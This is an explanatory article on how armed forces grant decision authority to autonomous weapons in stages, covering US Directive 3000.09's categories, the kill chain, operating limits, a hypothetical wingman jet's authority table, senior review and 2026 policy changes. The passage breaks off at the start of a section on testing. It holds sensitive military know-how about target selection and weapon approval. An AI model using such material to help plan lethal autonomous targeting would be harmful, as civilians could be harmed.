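# How armed forces grant decision authority to autonomous military systems in stages

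## What is handed over when a weapon system decides

Autonomy in a weapon system means that a machine makes a decision a person would otherwise make, such as which route to fly, where to point a radar, which object is an enemy, or when to fire. Armed forces tend to hand over these decisions one function at a time, starting with flying and then manoeuvring beside a crewed aircraft. They hand over choosing and attacking targets last, if at all. At each stage, someone has to state what the machine may now do, and someone has to judge whether the tests support that permission.

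The word "autonomy" has several competing definitions. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, offers a useful one, in which autonomy results from "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity to take action within specific boundaries" (quoted in C4ISRNET, *DoD releases autonomy study*, 2016). On that definition, a description of a system's autonomy must state which decision was delegated, who delegated it and within what boundaries, none of which can be inferred from how sophisticated the software is.

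### Ability and decision authority

Decision authority is permission for a machine to make a specified decision without prior approval. A responsible person or body grants this permission and can withdraw it. The machine's ability to make the decision depends on its hardware and software, and an order does not change it. A machine may therefore be able to make a decision it has no permission to make, or have permission to make one that is beyond its ability.

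The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril, can reportedly do more on their own than their users allow. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Altius can complete a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who watches and can step in. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must decide whether to engage each target the drone finds. Both claims rest largely on Anduril's own account, so the case illustrates the gap between what the drones can do and what they are allowed to do, but it is not a reliable measure of that gap.

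A machine's authority can also exceed its ability, when a commander permits something the machine does badly. To guard against this, the Defense Science Board wanted designers to build systems that let users tell, during operations, whether the machine is still inside its "envelope of competence", the conditions it can handle.

Inspecting a weapon does not reveal what its users permitted it to do. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 strike drone, states that a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. A 2021 United Nations report covered the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously, without a data link to any operator. Just Security notes that STM disputes this. Examining the drone closely could establish that such an attack was possible, but not which functions the Libyan crews had switched on.

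Flight autonomy is the software that flies an aircraft, handling take-off, navigation, stability and landing. Mission autonomy is the software that turns a tactical order, such as "search the valley to the north", into manoeuvres, sensor use and proposed weapon use. An aircraft with good flight autonomy but no mission autonomy will fly to the valley and circle there until someone tells it what to look at. The distinction is important for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the US Air Force's programme for uncrewed jets that fly as wingmen to crewed fighters.

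A weapon is not autonomous just because it flies without a pilot. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, a system that uses AI only for navigation or intelligence analysis does not necessarily qualify. Mission autonomy can also be located outside the aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, separates autonomy on the platform from a layer of software above it that assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of platforms at once. A drone with simple software may therefore be carrying out a decision that another machine made far away.

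### The three weapon categories

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update. The directive classifies weapons by a person's role in selecting and engaging targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the sophistication of the technology has almost no effect on the classification.

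A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to an enemy aircraft after the pilot has picked the target and launched. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who orders a weapon to attack any tank of a given model has therefore left the selection of targets to the machine.

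An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emitters and destroys those it finds. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the directive, though it needed no modern AI. The Defense Science Board, however, classed systems that follow fixed rules without deviation as merely automated, so a drone that attacks whatever matches a stored radar signal could be automated under the Board's definition and autonomous under the directive's.

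An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one that an operator can monitor and whose engagements the operator can halt before they do unacceptable damage. Shipboard defences against missiles are the familiar example. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, while a sailor watches and can stop it.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets by itself, but a semi-autonomous weapon by its makers' intention that it engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with dormant target-selection software might therefore pass as semi-autonomous. The directive narrows this gap by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from the senior review, an approval by high officials, only if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. It also makes combatant commanders,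 the officers in charge of US operations, responsible for keeping weapons within the exempt uses unless they have specific approval to go further.

Public debate mostly uses other terms. "Human in the loop" means that the machine waits for a person's approval before it attacks, and "human on the loop" means that it attacks unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service matches the first phrase to semi-autonomous weapons, the second to operator-supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" to autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. Outlook India cautions that states have not agreed on these phrases as legal categories.

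Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase does not appear in it. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person can meet the standard by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official states that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This is an assurance about current practice, which the department could change without breaching the directive.

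### The steps of an attack

"Select and engage" compresses a longer sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain. Armed forces divide it in different ways, but eight steps are enough to show where a machine can take over:

1. Find: a sensor detects an object.
2. Identify: someone or something works out what the object is.
3. Track: the sensor keeps its position up to date.
4. Choose: this object, and no other, becomes the target.
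5. Approve: a responsible person permits the attack.
6. Release: the weapon leaves the aircraft at a particular moment.
7. Guide: the weapon steers to the target.
8. Assess: someone checks what the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

People already divide these steps. According to CSIS, three to six people typically operate a single small drone on a strike mission in Ukraine, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides on the attack. Software can take over any one of these jobs without the others. Automatic target recognition, which does part of the identification, is already routine in Ukraine. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target, automated only the guidance. Operators flew the drone until its final dive, when it could keep pursuing the selected target even if the data link failed.

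Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over selecting the target. The machine may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon in. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, came close to the limit of this category. According to Just Security, the drones could correct their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact, while operators selected the final target groups on their screens.

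It is harder to tell who chose a target than the list suggests, because a target can be large or small. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, Ukrainian commanders and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that operators had directed the drone towards the station. They also concluded that software on board had then apparently picked out a specific object there, probably the propane tanks. People chose the target if it was the station, but the drone chose it if it was the tanks. Unless a permission states how large "the target" is, it will be unclear before every attack whether a person or the weapon is to choose it.

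*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives engineers a way to describe such mixtures of human and machine control by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Earlier work had rated a whole system on a single ten-level scale, from full human control to full machine control. In an attack, finding and tracking a target is information gathering, identifying it is analysis, choosing it and approving the strike is the decision, and releasing and guiding the weapon is action. Assessing the result provides new information, which starts the cycle again.

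The ladder is still useful for rating the decision. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, which corresponds to a human in the loop. At level 6 it carries out the option unless the person objects within a limited time, which corresponds to a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards it acts first and the person learns of it afterwards, if at all. A wingman aircraft might rate high on gathering information and low on deciding, and an average of the two ratings would not accurately describe either function.

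The paper also states that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot who used to search the sky and now approves one candidate on a screen still formally makes the decision. But software has already filtered what the pilot sees, and an aircraft that the software missed will never come up for approval. High automation in analysis can therefore reduce human control over a decision that nobody formally delegated.

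### Operating limits

The ratings describe how much a machine does, but not where, when or against what. Operating limits set the area, time, target types, weapons and conditions within which a permission holds. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

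Limits also make testing possible. If an autonomous aircraft had only the permission "may attack enemy aircraft", a tester would have to guess which enemy aircraft to test it against, in what weather, with how much civilian traffic nearby and against what jamming. Success in one set of conditions would be weak evidence about the others, and many failures would be impossible to count because the permission contains no rule precise enough to break.

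A narrower grant of authority might let the aircraft release one missile at an aircraft that the pilot has designated, inside a box of 60 by 40 kilometres, before 14:00, if no other aircraft is within 5 kilometres of the target. A tester can check each of these conditions. For example, the tester can have the target leave the box just after the pilot designates it, bring a second aircraft to within 4 kilometres of the target, or let the clock run past 14:00. In each trial, the aircraft should not fire. In its principles for AI generally, the Department of Defense similarly calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing within those uses over the system's whole life.

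A weapon system can enforce a time limit with a clock and an area limit with a position fix, although jamming can corrupt the fix. A limit on target types is harder to enforce because it depends on the identification software, which is often what is being tested. If that software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the aircraft breaks its limit but its log shows that it complied. A cautious authority would therefore combine a limit on target types with others that the software is less likely to misread.

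Limits can also become outdated during a mission. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one. A commander could settle this beforehand by adding an expiry time to the target designation, and a tester could then check that the drones turn back when the time runs out.

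### An authority table for an imagined wingman

Once somebody has named the functions and set the limits, they can write the permission on one page. The table describes a hypothetical uncrewed jet flying an air patrol beside a crewed fighter. Its last column covers a lost radio link, which the plan should include because the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure.

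*Illustration only. The aircraft, the rules and all the figures are invented.*

| Function | Who decides | Within what limits | What the aircraft does if the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off, navigate, land | Aircraft | Two named airfields; crosswind below 20 knots | Flies a stored route to the nearer airfield and lands |
| Keep clear of other aircraft | Aircraft | At least 150 metres from the crewed fighter | Widens the gap to 1,000 metres |
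| Manoeuvre | Pilot gives the order; aircraft picks the path | Patrol box of 60 by 40 km, for two hours | Breaks off and leaves the box |
| Find | Aircraft | Radar on only with the pilot's permission | Turns the radar off and uses cameras alone |
| Identify | Aircraft proposes; pilot confirms | Ten aircraft types; it labels all others "unknown" | Stores its proposals and acts on none |
| Track | Aircraft | Any object inside the box | Tracks by camera until it leaves the box |
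| Choose | Pilot | One particular flight of enemy aircraft | Accepts no new target |
| Approve | Pilot | One approval per missile, valid for 30 seconds | Cancels any unused approval |
| Release | Aircraft picks the moment | No other aircraft within 5 km of the target | Holds its weapons |
| Guide | Missile | The approved target only | A missile already in flight continues; if it loses the target, it destroys itself |
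| Assess | Aircraft sends images; pilot judges | No second shot without a new approval | Stores the images for later |

Directive 3000.09 requires the operator's controls to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, a division similar to the one in the "who decides" column.

As the table stands, the jet is a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the "choose" row were changed so that the aircraft could select any fighter of the ten listed types inside the box, and the "approve" row were removed, the jet would be an autonomous weapon system, because a list of types is not a specific target group. If the pilot could also watch each attack and halt it in time, the jet would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The airframe, radar, missile and flight software would be the same in every version.

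Much of the pressure to change those two rows comes from the last column. An uncrewed aircraft that holds its weapons whenever the link fails is of little use against an enemy who jams radios. The Congressional Research Service says the expected benefit of autonomous weapons is that they can operate when communications are degraded or absent, and CSIS calls the link to the operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. The directive allows a weapon to continue after its link fails if it can stay within its constraints. If it cannot, and no operator can answer, it can only end the engagement. Supervision also depends on the link, so an operator-supervised weapon that keeps attacking after its radio fails is unsupervised while the link is down.

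### Crediting the platform with one function's record

The usual mistake at this step is to call the whole aircraft "autonomous". The label sounds like a fact about the machine, and it makes it easy to apply evidence about one row of the table to another.

Suppose the imagined jet has flown 400 hours without an accident and, on those flights, proposed 12 identifications, 10 of them correct. The statement "400 safe hours of autonomous flight" is true and is good evidence for the navigation row. But the only evidence for the identification row is those 12 proposals, and there is none for the release row. An official who reads only the headline may assume that the weapon functions are as reliable as the autopilot. An official could also hold back a landing system that works because target recognition did poorly.

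Published accounts of real weapons use the label "autonomous" loosely. CSIS describes Russia's V2U attack drone as "fully autonomous" directly after saying that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". Both statements could be true if the drone selects and attacks targets by itself while people still plan most of the mission, but a reader would need a list of the functions it performs without human control to find that out. Reports of what the V2U can do also rely heavily on Ukrainian intelligence, which Just Security cites, and Russia is using the drone against Ukraine.

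Software that controls no aircraft also needs to be assessed function by function. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools such as databases or other software so that it can plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Its output can directly trigger a search, a message or a command to another program, instead of going to a person as a chatbot's text does. An agent at a headquarters could draft a target list, and so take over part of the choice of targets, without controlling any weapon. Just Security finds it unclear where such a use would fall among the Pentagon's categories.

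## Who must approve, and at which points

Someone has to sign a permission like the one in the wingman table. In the United States, every new weapon goes through purchasing, testing and legal checks, and the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 also requires a senior review for some autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so its 2026 documents refer to a Secretary of War.

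### Which weapons need the senior review

Suppose the imagined jet may attack any fighter of ten listed types inside its patrol box. It is then an autonomous weapon system, and it needs the senior review unless its intended use falls under one of four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
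- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three apply only to attacks on materiel, meaning equipment, not people. A jet hunting enemy fighters fits none of the four. If the pilot chose every target, the jet would be exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon. If it carried no weapons, the directive would not apply, because it excludes unarmed platforms. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and systems that are not weapons.

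The 2023 text widened the exemptions. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thinks the new text eased the development of some autonomous weapons, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense. The 2012 text already exempted automatic defences against massed attack, such as the automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis missile systems, and the 2023 text added "networked defense", in which the weapon can be far from the base it protects. If the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon may still fire. This could save a base if an enemy jams its communications just before a missile attack, but a fault could also cause the weapon to kill friendly forces. Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

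The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was also new. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depended heavily on the word "defending". He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it approached an enemy tank formation, it could fight without any senior approval as long as it did not target people, although tanks usually have crews. A programme office could similarly claim the exemption for the imagined jet by describing its missiles as protection for the jet, provided that a pilot could watch and halt each engagement.

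Programmes that claim an exemption must document the claim before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from the policy, engineering, purchasing, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive does not require the senior officials themselves to confirm that a weapon is exempt.

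An earlier approval can also cover a new version of a weapon, unless the algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. An approval to attack drones over the sea would presumably not extend to crewed aircraft over a city. A software update that changes how the weapon ranks its targets is harder to judge, because the directive does not define "substantially."

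### What each signature requires

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, must sign before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is the third signatory before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment is the third before fielding.

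For the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering the product, and for others it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making the weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, stressed in January 2023 that the directive's reviews do not cover the science and technology phase. Breaking Defense listed the Collaborative Combat Aircraft among the programmes still in that phase at the time. A laboratory can therefore build and fly an autonomous weapon before any senior official has approved it.

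The directive lists what the officials must verify each time:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that controls, doctrine, tactics and training allow it |
| Time and area limits | The design keeps engagements within them; otherwise the weapon stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
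| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for its use account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safety and cyber protections are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in use, data and environment |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
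| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate; controls are easy to understand and give clear ways to switch functions on and off |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's principles | Use will be consistent with the principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The officials mostly judge designs and plans at the development request and demonstrations at the fielding request. For the imagined jet, the development request might include drawings of a display that shows the pilot which aircraft the jet is about to attack. The fielding request would need evidence that trained pilots had understood the display and stopped the jet in time while busy flying their own fighters.

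Two of the design checks have no equivalent in the list for fielding. The directive's general policy still requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon stays within its time and area limits, so a weapon that exceeds them should fail testing anyway. Neither list sets a numerical threshold. The directive calls for the chance of attacking the wrong target to fall to "acceptable levels", and the officials decide what is acceptable for a given weapon.

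### The waiver and the record of use

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request the waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for the waiver. Its separate requirements for testing, legal review and operator training still apply when the senior review is waived.

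Little is publicly known about how often the department has used either procedure. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. At a briefing on 30 January 2023 for groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Pentagon officials were asked about past use and declined to comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham, the campaign's founding coordinator. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

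Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations for the 2019 answer. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that were. The first would not be surprising, since a programme can avoid the review by leaving the choice of targets to an operator. The answer is seven years old and cannot support a claim about the review's use today.

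The Congressional Research Service lists three laws Congress has since passed that require the Secretary of Defense to inform the defence committees. The Secretary must tell them of any waiver, notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days, and submit a yearly report until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees may therefore know how many weapons have passed the review, even if the public does not.

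### Legal, safety and airworthiness reviews

The exempt weapons still need other approvals. Whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, the directive requires a legal review of whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The lawyers might ask whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target without also striking whatever is nearby. The answer depends on the intended use, so a weapon that is lawful over open sea may not be lawful over a town.

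A weapons-safety review covers possible accidents, such as a missile igniting while a ground crew is loading it or a software fault releasing it over a friendly airfield. For aircraft, the service's engineers also judge airworthiness, the ability to fly safely within stated limits of speed, weight and weather. Airworthiness approval mainly concerns the flight functions at the top of the wingman table.

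The imagined jet could pass all three of these reviews and still fail the senior review, for example because pilots could not tell which aircraft it was about to attack. Even if it passed the senior review, a flaw in its wing design could keep it on the ground.

None of these approvals permits a particular attack. Once a weapon is fielded, the commander decides when and where to use it, following the rules of engagement and in keeping with how the weapon was tested and approved. The commander may set much narrower limits than the reviewers did.

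### The revision ordered in June 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as an order to speed up the adoption of AI that also revokes certain Biden administration restrictions.

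The memorandum requires the updated directive to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and to fit the memorandum's general policy, but it does not specify what should change. The general policy could support either a looser or a stricter text. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be rigorously tested, reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The policy also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, a sensitive subject after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic earlier in the year.

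As of 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, news searches had found no report of a revised directive. The department may have issued one without announcing it, since the law requires it to notify only the congressional committees. The January 2023 text is the latest version known to be in force.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to a hurried revision. In the letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that US forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and that a host government might withdraw both after an American weapon killed its citizens. An adversary would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a host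 country. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this risk, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their soil, and who was responsible for preventing civilian harm. The letter cites no case of such manipulation and does not establish how likely it is.

A revision could also change the definitions, which determine what the officials review. Just Security argued in July 2026 that the definitions should be updated rather than overhauled. An update would have to settle questions like the one raised by its example of a drone swarm whose target formation has scattered. Another question arises from the CSIS distinction between software on a drone and software that assigns tasks to thousands of drones. A reviewer who examined a single drone might class it as semi-autonomous because its targets arrive from outside, without noticing that another program had chosen them.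 Defining the weapon system to include that program would bring the choice of targets back under review.

The department also approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026, and Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon saw a bigger role for AI in setting military targets. Doctrine guides the staffs who choose and rank targets but does not approve weapons. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so a program that recommends targets to a headquarters may never need the senior review, even if officers accept nearly all its recommendations.

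### The Senate committee's draft bill

The department created the senior review and can change it. The draft defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 would alter that by putting the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished the draft on 10 June, five days after the president ordered the revision.

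The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specifies some of what it requires. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its operation, and a fail-safe must let them take manual control. The system must send them adequate monitoring data and record its target selection and the logic behind it. The draft also sets testing criteria for the Pentagon's operational test office to apply, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would not ban them from nuclear targeting.

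These rules would still let the department build autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reads the draft as largely endorsing such weapons, and under the draft, the department should "maximize uses" of the technology. The record of target selection would probably help later reviewers most, because they could see why a weapon chose a target as well as whether it hit.

The bill has stalled. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, reports that a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, and that the Senate had not taken up the bill since. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. Committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise in November, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also describes the negotiations as under way. Both versions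 expire if Congress does not enact a final bill before 3 January 2027.

The proposal could survive expiry. The autonomy provisions largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig expects Reed to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee in the new Congress.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth has already changed the approval process for one kind of equipment. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo on systems that detect and stop hostile drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out the new rules, in which "UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft systems:

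- When tests show low or manageable risk, officials issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while others finish the paperwork.
- Commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
- An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the applicant informs the Secretary's office.
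- Services reuse one another's approvals and test results, and do not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish a weapon's review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

The memo also aims to shorten the queues for connecting equipment to military networks and for permission to use radio frequencies. It does not change the existing rules on operational use or authorise anyone to break the law, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. On 10 November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had since issued a corrected copy, so some of these details may have changed.

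An interim approval is sensible if its limits match the evidence. A base commander might receive permission to use a new drone jammer for 60 days, only at night and only when no civil aircraft is nearby, while testers complete the remaining trials. Because the permission expires, someone has to look at the results. Without an expiry date or a stated condition, an interim approval could become permanent because nobody returned to it.

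Under the rule on refusals, an official who refuses approval must now defend the decision in writing to a body whose purpose is to speed up fielding. The published summaries include no equivalent duty to explain an approval. The rule may correct an older bias toward refusal, since officials seldom take the blame for an attack that a delayed system would have stopped, but it also makes it easier to approve a system despite doubts than to refuse one with good reason.

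Reusing test results can save months if the conditions match. A jammer's success at a desert base does not show that it is safe beside a city airport. The memo partly addresses this by limiting reused safety reviews to the same configuration and use.

The memo does not create an exemption from the senior review. Many counter-drone weapons are probably exempt already, because a supervised gun that protects a staffed base from a drone swarm fits the directive's exemption for local defence. Delays to those weapons must come from the other approvals, which the memo tries to shorten.

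### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic systems. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would build and supply such systems for all the services, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command does not yet exist in law. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to the president and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

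A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, as Vincent points out. The memo schedules discussions with Congress about the necessary powers by the end of December, and notes that the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation. The Senate draft contains a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which Greenberg Traurig lists among the unresolved differences with the House. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the plan in the final bill as weak. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds depend on a separate budget bill that may not pass.

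Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could change who asks for approval. Under Directive 3000.09, the services and defence agencies develop and test a weapon, obtain its legal review and submit it to the senior officials. Combatant commanders use the weapon within the limits of its approval. The new command might do both, so the same general could be responsible for the test record and for fielding weapons quickly. US Special Operations Command is a precedent, because the directive already gives it both sets of duties. The senior officials would remain outside the new command, so their review would be a more important check than it is when one organisation builds a weapon and another uses it.

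### Britain, Australia and the Geneva talks

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons. Each main defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, teams assess the ethical risks of their projects, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. JSP 936 would cover a target-recommendation program that falls outside the American Directive 3000.09 because it is not a weapon. An older weapon that picks targets by fixed rules could need the American senior review but fall outside JSP 936. Britain reviews the legality of all new weapons separately, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires.

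Australia is bound by the same article. In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it described a "system of control" that covers design, testing, training, rules for the use of force, and evaluation after an attack. Australia treats human control as the combined effect of many ordinary military decisions, whereas the American directive concentrates its special approvals at two points. The Australian approach usefully includes the commander's choices on the day of an attack, but it makes it harder to name one person who accepted the risk of letting a machine select targets.

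No treaty sets a common procedure for autonomous weapons, and none is close. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva by agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a newsletter drawing on reports by Reuters, the *Guardian* and others, reports that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. The instrument may not be legally binding, and any single country can block it because every member must consent.

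### Whether approval should be faster

A base without a working counter-drone system is exposed while officials review the forms, and Hegseth argued in his September speech that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". According to the Reuters report in the Straits Times, drones have caused about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure supports buying drones quickly, but it is weaker evidence for letting them choose their own targets, since people have controlled many of those drones remotely.

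Software also goes out of date. If an enemy changes its decoys every few weeks, a weapon approved against last spring's decoys may fail by autumn. Yet under the directive, a substantial change in expected countermeasures can require two new senior approvals. A faster procedure for updates that stay within agreed limits would help, and officials could approve the original weapon as carefully as they do now.

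The argument against faster review is that reviewers might miss problems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects and published its findings on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the directive requires monitoring to be in place before an autonomous weapon is fielded,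 so a team that does not know who will do the monitoring is not ready to request approval for fielding.

Both sides can overstate the effect of the senior review. If no weapon had needed it by 2019, then in its first seven years it had not caught a dangerous design, and it had not delayed any weapon, except perhaps by encouraging programmes to keep an operator in charge of targets. A clearer procedure can also save time without removing a check. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text, though longer than the old one, made approval easier because programme managers now knew which criteria they had to meet.

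The value of the time saved therefore depends on which step the department shortens. Accepting another service's radio-frequency clearance avoids duplicate work and loses little information. Fielding the hypothetical jet before pilots have shown that they can stop it would also save months, but officials would be approving it without the evidence the fielding review is meant to provide.

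## Building a test record in simulation and on substitute aircraft

A programme has to collect evidence for the fielding review long before it has a finished aircraft. Test teams usually start in simulation, move to real computers and controls on the ground, then fly the software on a substitute aircraft and later on the intended one. The tests become more realistic at each stage, but they cost more and a fault can do more damage.

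Practice varies, but a cautious team would want the following before each move:

- Before the ground tests, the software stays within its limits in simulation, across many starting positions, winds and equipment faults.
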